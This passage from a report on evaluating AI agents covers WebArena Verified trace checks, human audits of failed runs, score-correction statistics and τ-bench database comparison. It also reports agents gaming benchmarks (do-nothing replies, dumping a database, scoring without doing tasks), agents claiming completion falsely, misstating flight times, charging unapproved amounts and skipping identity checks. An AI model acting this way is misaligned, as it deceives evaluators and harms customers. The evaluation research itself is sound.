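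### What a network trace confirms

WebArena Verified also replaced the scripts that read web pages. Its evaluator uses a *network trace*, a log of the browser's requests and the responses to them. For the forum task, the evaluator could look for the request that submitted the post and a response with code 302, which redirects the browser to another page.

The evaluator therefore checks the agent's request and the status code of the server's response, but nothing else in the response. According to ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, a check can specify the address, the method, the submitted form data, the page the request came from and the status code. The evaluator can't confirm that particular text appears on a page.

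El Hattami and colleagues write that they verify "backend state" for tasks that change something. The released software infers the change from network traffic, and its trace check does not read the database after the run.

A success code is good evidence on an unmodified copy of a website, because working software rarely returns one when it hasn't saved the change. It would be poor evidence on the sites that Yin and colleagues built, where some faults make the site return a success code without changing anything. Code 302 is also ambiguous, because many websites use it both after saving a form and to send a visitor whose session has expired to the login page.

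A check can require the matching request to be the last relevant event in the trace, or it can accept a match anywhere. If it accepts a match anywhere, an agent could post the question, delete it and still pass, even though a script that read the forum at the end would find no post.

Traces do have practical advantages. A redesigned page doesn't break the check as long as the underlying requests stay the same. Researchers can also correct a task and rescore a saved trace without restarting the websites or paying for another run. A page script has to run before the next reset, which erases the state the agent left the site in.

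The drawback is that the result again depends on how the agent did the task. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tested Baya, an agent that writes a program in advance and then runs it through the websites' APIs. Baya can create the right forum post without sending the request a browser would send, so the trace check would fail it even though the post exists. For Baya, the researchers went back to checking answers and website contents, and turned URL checks into questions about information found only on the target page.

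This problem should seldom arise for an agent that uses a browser as a person would. When agents can also write code or call an API, it is better to check the stored record, as the original WebArena did. The most reliable check would probably use both the trace, to catch unwanted requests, and the database, to confirm the result.

### Tasks left out and the two Hard subsets

The audit didn't make every task usable. The researchers who tested Baya started from the corrected instructions and still classed 42 of 623 single-site tasks (6.7%) as ambiguous, underspecified or impossible to complete reliably, though this was the judgment of a team testing its own agent. *Web$hell* (2026) ran 789 of the 812 tasks because its researchers couldn't download the Wikipedia data needed for the other 23.

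The WebArena Verified paper also describes a smaller "Hard" subset of 137 tasks, which it says reduces the cost of evaluation by 83%. The released subset has 258 tasks, a number also given on the software's download page, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026). The page doesn't explain the difference, but the selection evidently changed between the paper and the release.

The 83% saving applies only to the smaller set and matches the cut in the number of tasks from 812 to 137. The 258-task set cuts the number by only 68%. A score on "WebArena Verified Hard" is therefore hard to interpret unless it comes with the number of tasks or the software version. Result files from the released evaluator record the version, along with digital fingerprints of the task data and the scoring code.

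### Scores in 2023 and now

The best agent in the original study used GPT-4 and passed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science graduate students passed 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks. About half of the students' failures came from misreading the request, giving an incomplete answer or leaving the work unfinished.

GPT-4 did worse, at 11.70%, when it was instructed to stop if a task seemed impossible. It then gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks. The published percentages imply that 28 of its 95 passes were on impossible tasks, which an empty reply can also pass.

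Agents have since reached roughly the students' level. Steel.dev's leaderboard of WebArena results lists WebTactix first at 74.3%, followed by OpAgent at 71.6% and ColorBrowserAgent at 71.2%. WebTactix passed 594 tasks, and its percentage leaves out 13 that received no verdict. Counting those as failures would give 73.2%. All three systems use models from 2025, so the best current models could probably score higher.

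GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% on WebArena Verified, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. Baya, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed 81.9% of the 581 tasks its researchers kept. Counting the 42 tasks they rejected as failures would lower its score to 76.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed only 52.3% of the 581 when it worked through a browser one step at a time, so a WebArena score depends heavily on the software around the model.

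Small gaps between published scores are hard to interpret because grading methods differ, and these differences can shift a score by a few points even when the system is no better or worse at using websites. *Surfer 2* (2025), for instance, used a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges to assess answers, whereas the original benchmark used a single GPT-4 judge, and only for some questions.

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, obtained near-perfect WebArena scores without doing the tasks, as part of an audit of eight benchmarks. Buntz (2026) describes the audit in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*. A passing check is therefore evidence that an agent completed a task only if the agent cannot reach the grading material.

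Newer self-hosted tests are harder. *WebArena-Pro* has 300 tasks on 20 websites, and some require the agent to use audio or video. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the agents tested, completing 37.0% of the tasks in at most 50 steps each.

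## Human review of runs that automatic checks had failed

People can find out how often a script rejects good runs by reviewing the runs it failed. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed one model's failures on 165 of WebArena's tasks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks. Both found many wrong verdicts, but neither reviewed the runs that had passed.

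### The evidence needed to overturn a verdict

Gan and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which newer models have since surpassed, in four settings: with and without guides, and with a limit of 15 or 25 actions in each case. The guides described the usual route through the website without giving the answer. In every setting, the agent kept a written memory, and after each action it compared the result with what it had intended and noted its progress.

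WebArena's own checks of answers, addresses and page contents scored each run first. Reviewers then examined every run that those checks had failed, using evidence in a fixed order of priority:

1. the state of the website, where a record of it was available
2. screenshots from before and after each action
3. the log of whether each action worked
4. the agent's final answer
5. the agent's own memory and analysis

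The agent's notes rank last as evidence and can never override what the website shows. In the best of the four settings, 102 runs still counted as failures after the review. In seven of those runs, the agent had recorded in its memory that the task was 100% complete.

A reviewer could change a fail to a pass only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the task's requirements and a known weakness of the evaluator explained the rejection. Acceptable reasons included an equivalent answer in another format, harmless extra text, a different order when the task didn't specify the order, and a change to the website that the script had missed. Reviewers could not accept a half-completed form, an answer the agent had inferred without seeing it on a page, or a stated intention. They recorded the evidence and a reason code for each correction, and sent ambiguous cases to a second reviewer.

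One task was to produce a February sales report. The agent entered the correct dates but stopped before running the report. Its memory recorded substantial progress, but the report didn't exist, so the run still counted as a failure after human review.

Another task was to find the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. The agent found the answer, about three hours and 24 minutes, within four steps. It then tried to finish with commands in an invalid format, and the system still recorded an error when the agent later exited correctly. Gan and colleagues present this as sound work that the evaluation didn't recognize. This is debatable because the reviewers also named invalid commands as the main cause of nine genuine failures. The fairest test is probably whether the user would have received the answer.

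Some agents reach the right state and then spoil it by continuing to click. Someone replaying the run might give credit for the moment when everything was correct. To avoid this, Gan and colleagues checked whether the correct state lasted and whether the agent gave any answer the task required.

Their evidence may have been weaker than the ranking suggests. For each step they kept the page address, a simplified copy of the page and the screenshots, but they don't mention keeping a copy of the website's database, so the reviewers probably judged many changes from what the pages displayed.

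### How far the scores moved

| Setting | Action limit | Passes before review | Verdicts overturned | Passes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 15 | 49 (29.7%) | 9 | 58 (35.2%) |
| Memory and guides | 15 | 49 (29.7%) | 12 | 61 (37.0%) |
| Memory only | 25 | 43 (26.1%) | 14 | 57 (34.5%) |
| Memory and guides | 25 | 51 (30.9%) | 12 | 63 (38.2%) |
| All runs | | 192 of 660 (29.1%) | 47 | 239 of 660 (36.2%) |

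The reviewers overturned 47 of 468 failures, or 10%. This raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points, depending on the setting, which is a large correction for an agent with such low scores. In the worst case, the evaluator had failed almost a quarter of the runs that the reviewers counted as successes.

The review also changed how the settings compared. Before it, the agent without guides passed six fewer tasks with a limit of 25 actions than with 15. Afterward, the difference was one task. The guides' advantage at 25 actions shrank from eight tasks to six, and an advantage of six could easily be due to chance. With guides, the agent completed 20 tasks that it failed without them, but failed 14 that it completed without them (p = 0.39). Each setting had only one run per task.

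The reviewers' software showed the original verdict and put the different settings side by side, so a reviewer who expected the guides to help could have judged the runs with guides more generously. The totals show no obvious sign of this, since the reviewers overturned 24 verdicts in the settings with guides and 23 in those without.

Gan and colleagues also ran a much smaller model, Qwen3.5 9B, but didn't review its failures. Its best score of 18.8% can therefore be compared only with GPT-5.5's scores from before the review.

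### An audit of five benchmarks

Dong and colleagues used existing recordings and ran no agents themselves. They took the web runs from AgentRewardBench, a public collection of agent runs with human labels, and the desktop runs from a repaired version of OSWorld. They selected failures at random within groups, so that no single agent or application would dominate. Of the 158 runs they selected, they used eight to refine the labeling instructions and audited the other 150.

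Each run received one of four labels:

- **Genuine failure:** the agent did not do the task.
- **False fail:** the agent did the task, but the evaluator rejected it.
- **Broken task:** the task was impossible, its reference answer was out of date, or a fault in the environment blocked the agent.
- **Unclear:** the recording did not contain enough evidence to decide.

Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, first labeled all 150 runs independently. For runs they judged to be genuine failures, they also chose a cause, such as bad planning or a click in the wrong place. They disagreed about the label or the cause on 74 runs, but about the label on only 11 of those.

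Two groups of people then labeled all 74 disputed runs and 30 others on which the models had agreed. Neither group saw the models' labels or the other group's. If the two groups agreed, their label was final; otherwise, a majority vote decided. For the remaining 46 runs, Dong and colleagues accepted the label both models had given, without a human check.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Genuine | False fail | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
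|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Overall, 15.3% of the fail verdicts were wrong (95% interval: 10.4% to 22.0%). False fails made up 10.7% of the sample, and broken tasks made up 4.7%.

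WebArena and AssistantBench have the same error rate for different reasons. All five of WebArena's errors were runs that answer matching wrongly marked as failures. In one, the agent correctly identified which five of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book, but the evaluator rejected its list. AssistantBench tasks run on the live web, and all five of its errors were broken tasks. One agent looking for a restaurant got an error from the search engine DuckDuckGo, and then Google showed it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block bots.

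Dong and colleagues count fails on broken tasks as wrong verdicts, but the evaluator correctly failed those runs because the agents hadn't done what the user asked. In one OSWorld task, the user asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. Such tasks are invalid and should be removed from the benchmark. A fail should be changed to a success only if the agent did complete the task.

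WorkArena tests agents on ServiceNow's business software and checks particular records and fields. None of its 24 fail verdicts was wrong, an encouraging result for checks that don't depend on how an agent phrases an answer. Such checks can still be wrong, since OSWorld also checks the final state and had eight false fails. The groups are also very small. The method used for the overall interval gives a true error rate of up to 14% for WorkArena and between about 10% and 42% for WebArena.

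These percentages also depend on how good the agents were. Suppose an evaluator misses one in ten real successes and never passes a failed run. An agent that succeeds in 20 runs out of 100 will have 82 recorded failures, of which two (2.4%) are wrong. An agent that succeeds in 80 will have 28 recorded failures, of which eight (29%) are wrong. As agents improve, a larger share of their recorded failures will be the evaluator's mistakes, even if the evaluator stays the same.

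### What reviewers miss without screenshots

To test how much the labels depended on the evidence, Dong and colleagues had both models label the runs again without screenshots. GPT-5.5 changed its verdict on 12 runs and Claude on 13. GPT-5.5 found 8 false fails instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. Agreement between the models fell from a kappa of 0.71 to 0.60.

The models found fewer of the evaluator's mistakes when they had less evidence, so a review based on little evidence can make an evaluator look better than it is. Screenshots can also miss things, such as whether a website saved a setting, and Dong and colleagues couldn't reopen a page or query a database to check.

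The reviewers often disagreed even when they saw the same screenshots. The two human groups gave different labels to 15 of the 104 runs they both reviewed, for a kappa of 0.59. Agreement between people and models was much lower, with kappas from 0.19 to 0.32. On these runs, Claude judged 7.7% of the fail verdicts to be wrong, while one of the human groups judged 20.2% to be wrong. Dong and colleagues included every run on which the models had disagreed, so agreement on a random sample would probably be higher. Still, the 10.4% to 22.0% interval accounts only for chance in which runs they sampled, and the choice of reviewers may affect the estimate about as much.

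### Why reviewing only failures can mislead

Reviewers who check only failed runs can correct false fails but not false passes, so their corrections can only raise a score. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their audit provides no evidence about false passes. Gan and colleagues publish corrected scores, so the problem affects their results more directly.

Medical researchers call a related problem verification bias, which arises when the result of one test determines who gets a more reliable one. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased when reporting the results* (Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues, 2010) analyzes cancer screening trials in which only people with a negative first test receive a second. It notes that the second test's accuracy in that group may differ from its accuracy in everyone.

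A review of failures can even spoil a correct score. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and really succeeds in 40.

| | Agent did the task | Agent did not do it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator passes the run | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Evaluator fails the run | 6 | 54 | 60 |

Suppose an evaluator passes 40 of 100 runs, and its six false passes and six false fails cancel out, so the 40% success rate it reports is correct. If a perfect reviewer then checks only the 60 failures and overturns the six false fails, the reported rate rises to 46%, although the true rate is still 40%.

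The original score is wrong by the difference between the number of false passes and the number of false fails. A perfect review of the failures corrects every false fail, so the score is then wrong by the number of false passes. The review therefore brings the score closer to the truth only if there were more than twice as many false fails as false passes.

Gan and colleagues' reviewers found 47 false fails, but nobody checked the 192 passes. If the reviewers found every false fail and made no mistakes, the correction made the overall score more accurate as long as fewer than 24 of the passes, or about one in eight, were false. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's flaws inflate scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. If those figures are percentage points and also apply to this smaller set of tasks, they would imply between nine and 34 false passes in 660 runs. That range includes 24, so the corrected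 scores may or may not be closer to the truth.

Gan and colleagues mention another possible source of false passes. In at least one task, changes from one run may still have been present when the next began, which could have let an agent pass without doing anything.

Evidence from other benchmarks is mixed. The OSWorld audit in *Agentic Reward Modeling* found no false passes. But when an expert working with Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 AgentRewardBench runs that human annotators had labeled successful, the expert judged eight to be failures. In one of the eight, the task was to open the listing whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened a mattress listing with a phone screenshot. The original labels came from people rather than a script, and a single expert may also be wrong, but the result shows that passes need checking even when a person gave them.

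### Sampling passes as well as failures

A better review takes a random sample of the passes and another of the failures. Reviewers should see the two samples mixed together, without the original verdicts. At least two people should judge each run independently, with access to the website's records where possible. Records matter especially for passes, because a duplicate order or a deleted post may not appear in any screenshot.

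Suppose the evaluator passes 400 runs out of 1,000, and reviewers examine 100 passes and 100 failures. They confirm 85 of the passes and overturn ten of the failures. The estimated success rate is

0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.34 + 0.06 = 0.40.

The evaluator passed 40% of all runs and failed 60%, but the sample contains equal numbers of passes and failures. The weights of 0.40 and 0.60 correct for this difference. A review of the failures alone would have given 46% again.

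Reviewing passed runs as well needn't add much work. Gan and colleagues had already examined 468 failures, so checking all 192 passes would have added about 40% to the work, and checking a random 60 would have added about 13%. Very small samples are less useful, because even if reviewers found no errors in 30 passes, the true share of false passes could still be as high as 11%.

If researchers already know how often an evaluator makes each kind of error, they can correct a score without reviewing the new runs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

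θ = (p + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

Here θ is the estimated true success rate, p is the share of runs that the evaluator passes, r is the evaluator's recall, and s is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. In the 100-run example, p is 0.40, r is 34/40 = 0.85 and s is 54/60 = 0.90. The estimate is 0.30/0.75, or 40%, which matches the true success rate. If an evaluator's verdicts are unrelated to whether the runs succeeded, r and s add up to 1 and the formula divides by zero.

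Both papers are about model judges, but the formula works equally well for scripts. It requires a labeled sample that includes passes, because researchers can't calculate r or s by reviewing only failures. To calculate r, for example, they must know how many of the passes were real successes.

The formula also assumes that the evaluator makes errors at the same rates on the new runs as on the labeled ones. Those rates may differ even for a single model. In Gan and colleagues' audit, recall ranged from about 75% to 84% across the four settings, assuming every unreviewed pass was genuine. Some of that variation may be chance, but the evaluator's recall could easily differ for an agent that formats its answers differently, so it is safer to label new runs for each agent.

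The OSWorld review in *Agentic Reward Modeling* covered every pass and every failure, not just a sample. Two annotators examined the failures and overturned a verdict only if both agreed. In one run wrongly marked as a failure, the agent had changed Chrome's language to Korean with typed commands instead of the browser's menus. In another, the agent had to name a photo after the mountain it showed. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", which the script rejected, although it accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg".

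The corrected labels also raised the measured precision of the researchers' own model judge. On runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge's precision was 79.2% measured against the scripts' verdicts and 94.0% measured against the human-reviewed ones. Most of the runs that the judge seemed to have passed wrongly were successes that the scripts had missed.

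## Comparing databases after the task: τ-bench

WebArena's scripts check for changes only where the designers expected them. A broader method compares the whole database with the one that a correct run would have left. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, used this method in τ-bench, a benchmark it released in 2024. The agent handles requests from customers of an imaginary airline or online shop. Instead of a browser, it uses *tools*, functions that read or write records directly, such as one that cancels a reservation. The same comparison works for any web service whose records the evaluator can read, because a record looks the same whether a function call or a button click changed it.

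### How the comparison works

A second language model plays the customer, with instructions on what to ask for and what to accept. The agent talks with the customer and has a policy document that covers, for example, which tickets customers may cancel. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the benchmark's second version, lists 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations in the airline database. The agent has six tools that read the database and six that write to it.

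For each task, the designers write down one correct sequence of tool calls. The evaluator runs those calls on a fresh copy of the starting database to produce the expected database, D*. The agent starts from another copy and leaves behind a database D_T. The rule is then:

Pass = 1 if D_T = D*, and 0 otherwise.

On some tasks the agent must also give the customer particular information, and the evaluator searches the agent's messages for it.

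The written sequence resembles the recorded demonstrations used in action matching, but its main job is to produce D*, and the agent may take another route. (τ-bench also introduced pass^k, a measure of whether an agent succeeds in every one of k runs.)

### One rebooking

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a run in which the model Kimi-K2-Thinking served a customer named Aarav Garcia. Garcia had a business-class reservation from Atlanta to Philadelphia on May 23 and wanted the cheapest economy flight the next day. Newark was also an acceptable destination because Garcia lives in Princeton.

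| Reservation M05KNL | Before | Expected | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 23 | May 24 | May 24 |
| Cabin | Business | Economy | Economy |
| Connection | Chicago | New York | New York |
| New flights | – | HAT110 and HAT172 | HAT110 and HAT172 |
| Fare | $2,787 | $207 | $207 |
| Refund paid to | – | Gift card | Gift card |

The last two columns match, so the run passed. The agent had mistyped Garcia's user ID on its first attempt and had searched for flights to Newark, but neither step changed a record.

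If the agent had booked the cheapest route to Newark, the run would have failed, because that route cost $236. It would also have failed if the agent had made the right change and then cancelled Garcia's other reservation. A script that looked up only M05KNL would have missed the cancellation.

### What the comparison must include

Zhu and colleagues set three requirements for checks of this kind:

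- The target must include every end state that a successful run could produce.
- The comparison must cover irrelevant state as well as relevant state, so that it detects side effects.
- The target must be complex enough that an agent can't reach it with random or trivial changes.

τ-bench does best on side effects, because it compares the whole database. Even so, it can detect only what the simulation records. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), an audit of the tools in several benchmarks, found that cancelling a reservation in the airline simulation doesn't release the seats. A comment in the code reads "Seats release not implemented!!!" The comparison can't expose this gap, because the evaluator uses the same tools to build the expected database. If the annotated solution cancels a reservation, the seats stay occupied in both copies and the two databases still match.

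Covering every acceptable end state is harder, since one sequence of calls produces only one target. Cao and colleagues describe a customer, Sophia Taylor, who asked to cancel a basic economy ticket because of a family emergency. GPT-5 refused to cancel the ticket, change its date or add insurance, as the policy required. It offered a new booking for $186, which the policy allowed. The customer accepted, but the simulator ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking.

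The run passed because the database hadn't changed. If the conversation had lasted one more turn, the agent would have made a legitimate booking that the customer wanted, and the run would have failed. The task's written conditions required only that the agent not cancel the original reservation or change its flight. The new booking would have met both conditions, so the run would have passed a check against them while failing the database comparison.

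It is less clear whether Claude Opus 4.5 should have lost marks for the loopholes it found in the airline's policy. Basic economy passengers can't change flights but can change cabin, so the model proposed upgrading the ticket first and then changing the flight. It also cancelled tickets and rebooked them, reasoning that this wasn't a modification. Anthropic says the policy was meant to prevent this result, and clearer wording stopped the behavior. Whether the target should have included the rebooked flight depends on what the airline intended, which the database doesn't record. Anthropic advises against using the airline tasks to compare models.

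### The agent that does nothing

τ-bench fails the requirement for a nontrivial target whenever the customer asks for something the policy forbids, because the expected database is then the starting database. Such requests make up the 38% of airline tasks (19 of 50) that an agent can pass by returning empty replies, and 6% of the retail tasks.

Zhu and colleagues point out that the do-nothing agent outscored a GPT-4o agent, which passed 35% of the airline tasks. The GPT-4o agent must therefore have failed some of the impossible requests, presumably by making changes it should have refused to make. So these tasks do measure restraint, though not knowledge of the fare rules.

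The check on messages has a similar weakness. On 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, the evaluator looks for text copied from the database, so an agent can pass by sending the customer the entire database. An agent that uses both tricks can pass 40% of the airline tasks.

When the right result is no change to the database, an agent that does nothing passes, and designers can't prevent this by making the target more complex. The simplest fix is to report the score on impossible requests separately. Designers could also pair each impossible request with a nearly identical one that the policy allows, such as the same cancellation for a refundable ticket. An agent that does nothing would then fail one request in each pair. Ramesh and colleagues used the same idea when they ran each instruction with a setting switched on and then off.

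A do-nothing run is also an easy way to test a new benchmark. *Veritas* (2026), a system for generating and testing checks, tried one on 72 usable tasks from Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, and the run failed every task. For airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, Veritas derives test sequences from the expected actions and runs each in a fresh environment.

### What later versions changed

τ²-bench, released in June 2025, added a telecom company whose customers have tools of their own. A customer with no mobile data may have to turn off airplane mode, and the agent can't do it for them. The final state therefore includes the customer's simulated phone as well as the company's records.

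Telecom tasks check the final state against *assertions* instead of comparing whole databases. An assertion is a condition the state must meet, such as the phone showing a connection. Each task also has functions that create a problem and functions that solve it. Software combines these parts into 2,285 tasks, of which Barres and colleagues selected 114. The software verifies that the solution satisfies every assertion and that the problem remains until the solution's last step, so an agent that does nothing should fail every telecom task.

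Assertions accept any end state that meets their conditions, so they allow for solutions the designers didn't think of. They ignore everything outside those conditions, though. If an agent restores a customer's data connection and also switches them to a more expensive plan, a check on the connection alone will pass it. Faults in the tools can also matter more with assertions. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* reports that the requirement for an active line was switched off in the tool for topping up data. It identifies 1,120 tasks whose expected solution uses that tool and which are graded by assertions alone.

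The new design also made the simulated customer more reliable. Barres and colleagues found errors by the customer in 16% of telecom conversations and critical errors in 6%, compared with 40% and 12% in retail. If the customer asks for the wrong thing, the database can end up with the wrong records even when the agent does its job, and the agent will still fail the task.

Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, part of a leaderboard of agent results, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. The other 26 tasks make up 52% of the set, so any higher score must include passes on faulty tasks. The leaderboard now takes its main results from those 26. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, some of the excluded tasks referred to dates that had already passed, which made the requested action impossible.

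An audit at Amazon supplied many of the corrections. The associated paper, *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), also analyzed which mistakes lead to failure. Each additional deviation in an action that changes records cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. A 92% cut in the odds would lower an even chance of success to about 7%. However, the scoring method partly guarantees a strong effect, because only such actions can make the final database differ from the target.

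Sierra included these corrections in τ³-bench, released in March 2026. *𝜏³-Bench* also describes new banking tasks, in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. To resolve a disputed payment, for example, the agent may have to freeze the card, open a dispute and issue a temporary credit. Success still depends on whether the agent made the right updates to the database. GPT-5.2, since surpassed, completed about 25% of these tasks, and 40% when given the exact documents it needed.

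τ³-bench also has a spoken version with background noise and interruptions. The three voice systems tested completed between 26% and 38% of tasks under those conditions, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before answering. Many calls failed at authentication, after the agent misheard a name or email address. Transcription errors had also caused most of the failures in several of Fang and colleagues' telephone scams.

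Scores on the older tasks are now close to the maximum, and Stanford AIMS's database of AI tests marks the benchmark as saturated in its entry *tau2-bench*. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built harder tasks for the same three businesses, with less cooperative customers and misleading records, such as a suitable flight that is already full. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell from 82–94% to 28–61%. To make sure the targets were reachable, the team gave a test agent the expected calls in random order with some details removed, and kept only the tasks it could still complete.

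### The right database after the wrong procedure

Garcia's rebooking passed, but the agent made two serious mistakes during the conversation. One was telling Garcia that flight HAT172 left at 5 p.m., when the record listed 11 p.m. HAT172 was the second leg of the trip, so Garcia might have discovered the error during an unexpectedly long wait in New York.

The agent had also offered to pay the refund as a travel certificate, which the policy didn't allow. Garcia agreed, but the tool rejected the certificate, and the agent paid the refund to a gift card without asking for Garcia's consent to the change. The switch did little harm in this case, because the gift card was the expected method and Garcia's instructions said the original payment method was acceptable.

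Cao and colleagues call such a run a "corrupt success", meaning that the agent reached the correct end state but broke at least one of six conditions along the way:

- Its actions followed the policy.
- Its statements about the policy were accurate.
- It did what it claimed to have done.
- It reported prices, times and other data correctly.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's direct questions or explained why it couldn't.

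Three models each attempted every airline and retail task four times. GPT-5 judged each run using the policy, the expected result and the full transcript. A run counted toward the stricter success rate only if it passed the benchmark's own check and met all six conditions.

| Model | Tasks | Benchmark success rate | Stricter success rate | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
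| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The stricter rate also changes the ranking. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 7 percentage points under the benchmark's scoring but lost by 11 under the stricter rate.

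The researchers reviewed all 131 airline runs that the judge had called corrupt and rejected seven of those verdicts. In some of those seven runs, the simulator had ended the conversation before the agent could act. The review is good evidence that most reported violations were real, but the researchers didn't examine the successes the judge had cleared, so the true rates could be higher. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which is a reason for some caution about its lead.

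A bigger problem is that the six conditions count every violation equally, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. In one flagged run, Kimi-K2-Thinking said that basic economy tickets can't be modified, without mentioning that passengers may upgrade their cabin. In another, Mistral-Large-3 charged a customer $209 after the customer had agreed to pay $69. Each run counts as one corrupt success. The figures of 27% to 78% are therefore estimates of how often an agent that passed had broken at least one condition. A customer or airline would probably reject a smaller share of the passes.

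Some serious violations leave no trace in the database. A customer named Mei Brown falsely claimed Gold membership and asked for compensation. GPT-5 looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member, but described her as a Gold member in its note to a human colleague. The run passed because the database was supposed to stay unchanged, and it did. A colleague who trusted the note might have compensated her even though she wasn't eligible.

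### Trivial and serious breaches

In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) found an even higher rate of violations with AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has a language model check each run against them. They applied it to 424 runs from τ²-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one procedural rule in 48 (83%) of 58 runs that received a perfect score from the benchmark.

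Many of these violations were trivial. Of the 723 recorded for Claude, 449 were breaches of an instruction not to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message, and a customer would hardly notice them. Sharma and colleagues don't report how many of the 48 runs broke only this rule, so the 83% figure doesn't show how often a run with a perfect score had a serious problem.

Skipping the required calculator is harder to classify. The rule is meant to prevent wrong totals, but in one run the agent correctly added $248 and $259 without the calculator. Sharma and colleagues suggest that instructions should state which rules are mandatory and which are advisory.

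OpenAI's o4-mini made changes to accounts seven times without verifying the customer's identity. The final database can still be correct, because the simulated customers are who they claim to be. On a real service, skipping this check could let a stranger cancel someone's flight.

AgentPex also penalizes agents for departing from a plan that a model predicted. In one run, Claude correctly cancelled two duplicate reservations but lost points for not looking them up again afterward. Checking again is sensible because a tool can fail without reporting an error, but this step came from the predicted plan and was not necessarily an airline rule. AgentPex may also count the same mistake twice if it extracts one instruction as two rules.

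### Scoring procedure separately

These problems don't make the database comparison wrong about the database, so an evaluator can keep its verdict and report procedure as a second score, much as Rosset and colleagues separate process from outcome. Readers can then distinguish an agent that books the wrong flight from one that books the right flight but breaks a rule about messages. Separate scores also keep the repeatable database comparison apart from a model's judgment.

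Reviewing the conversation can't replace comparing the databases, because wrong records often don't show in what the agent and customer say to each other. Sharma and colleagues tested how well one of AgentPex's scores identified runs that had failed the benchmark. It reached 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and a cutoff of 65 out of 100 caught only 48% of the failures.

The main verdict should include procedure when the customer or the company would reject the result without it. An agent fails the task if it makes a payment the customer didn't approve, even if the amount is right, or changes an account without a required identity check. It also fails if it ignores a customer's instruction about how to do the task. Sophia Taylor, for example, said that she didn't want a transfer to another agent "under no circumstances", and the agent transferred her anyway. A rule about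 message format can stay in the second score unless the test is meant to check whether the agent follows instructions exactly.

Designers can often make these requirements part of the end state. A booking system could store the amount and payment method the customer approved, along with the time of the identity check, and the evaluator could compare those records with the payment. Tests of payment services already specify changes an agent must not make. A check of the end state would still miss Garcia's wrong departure time, because the agent stated it only in the conversation and the reservation was correct.

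## Checking bookings and payments in simulated services

τ-bench compares the final database with a single target, so it can fail an agent that reaches an acceptable result its designers didn't expect. Designers can allow for more results by listing the changes a run must make and the changes it must not make, as Yin and colleagues do for their tasks.

A program saves the state before and after the run and works out the difference, Δ, which is the set of records that the run added, removed or altered. If R is the set of required changes and F the set of forbidden ones, the rule is:

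Pass = 1 if R ⊆ Δ and Δ ∩ F = ∅, and 0 otherwise.

Δ must include every required change and no forbidden one. The choice of F determines how strict the check is. If F is empty, an agent can book the right room, cancel three other bookings and still pass. If F includes every change outside R, the check amounts to comparing the database with a single target state. For any F between these extremes, designers must guess what an agent might break.

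### Booking a stay in REAL

*REAL* (2025), a benchmark by Garg, Caples and colleagues, has 112 tasks on copies of 11 commercial websites, including Airbnb, Amazon and Uber. The copies keep their records in the browser's *local storage*, where websites can save data on the user's machine. When the agent finishes, a program finds what changed in the storage and checks the changes against a list of expected values, all of which must match exactly. If the task asks for information, a model judge grades the agent's final reply using a rubric written for that task. Some tasks need both checks, such as buying an item and reporting its price.

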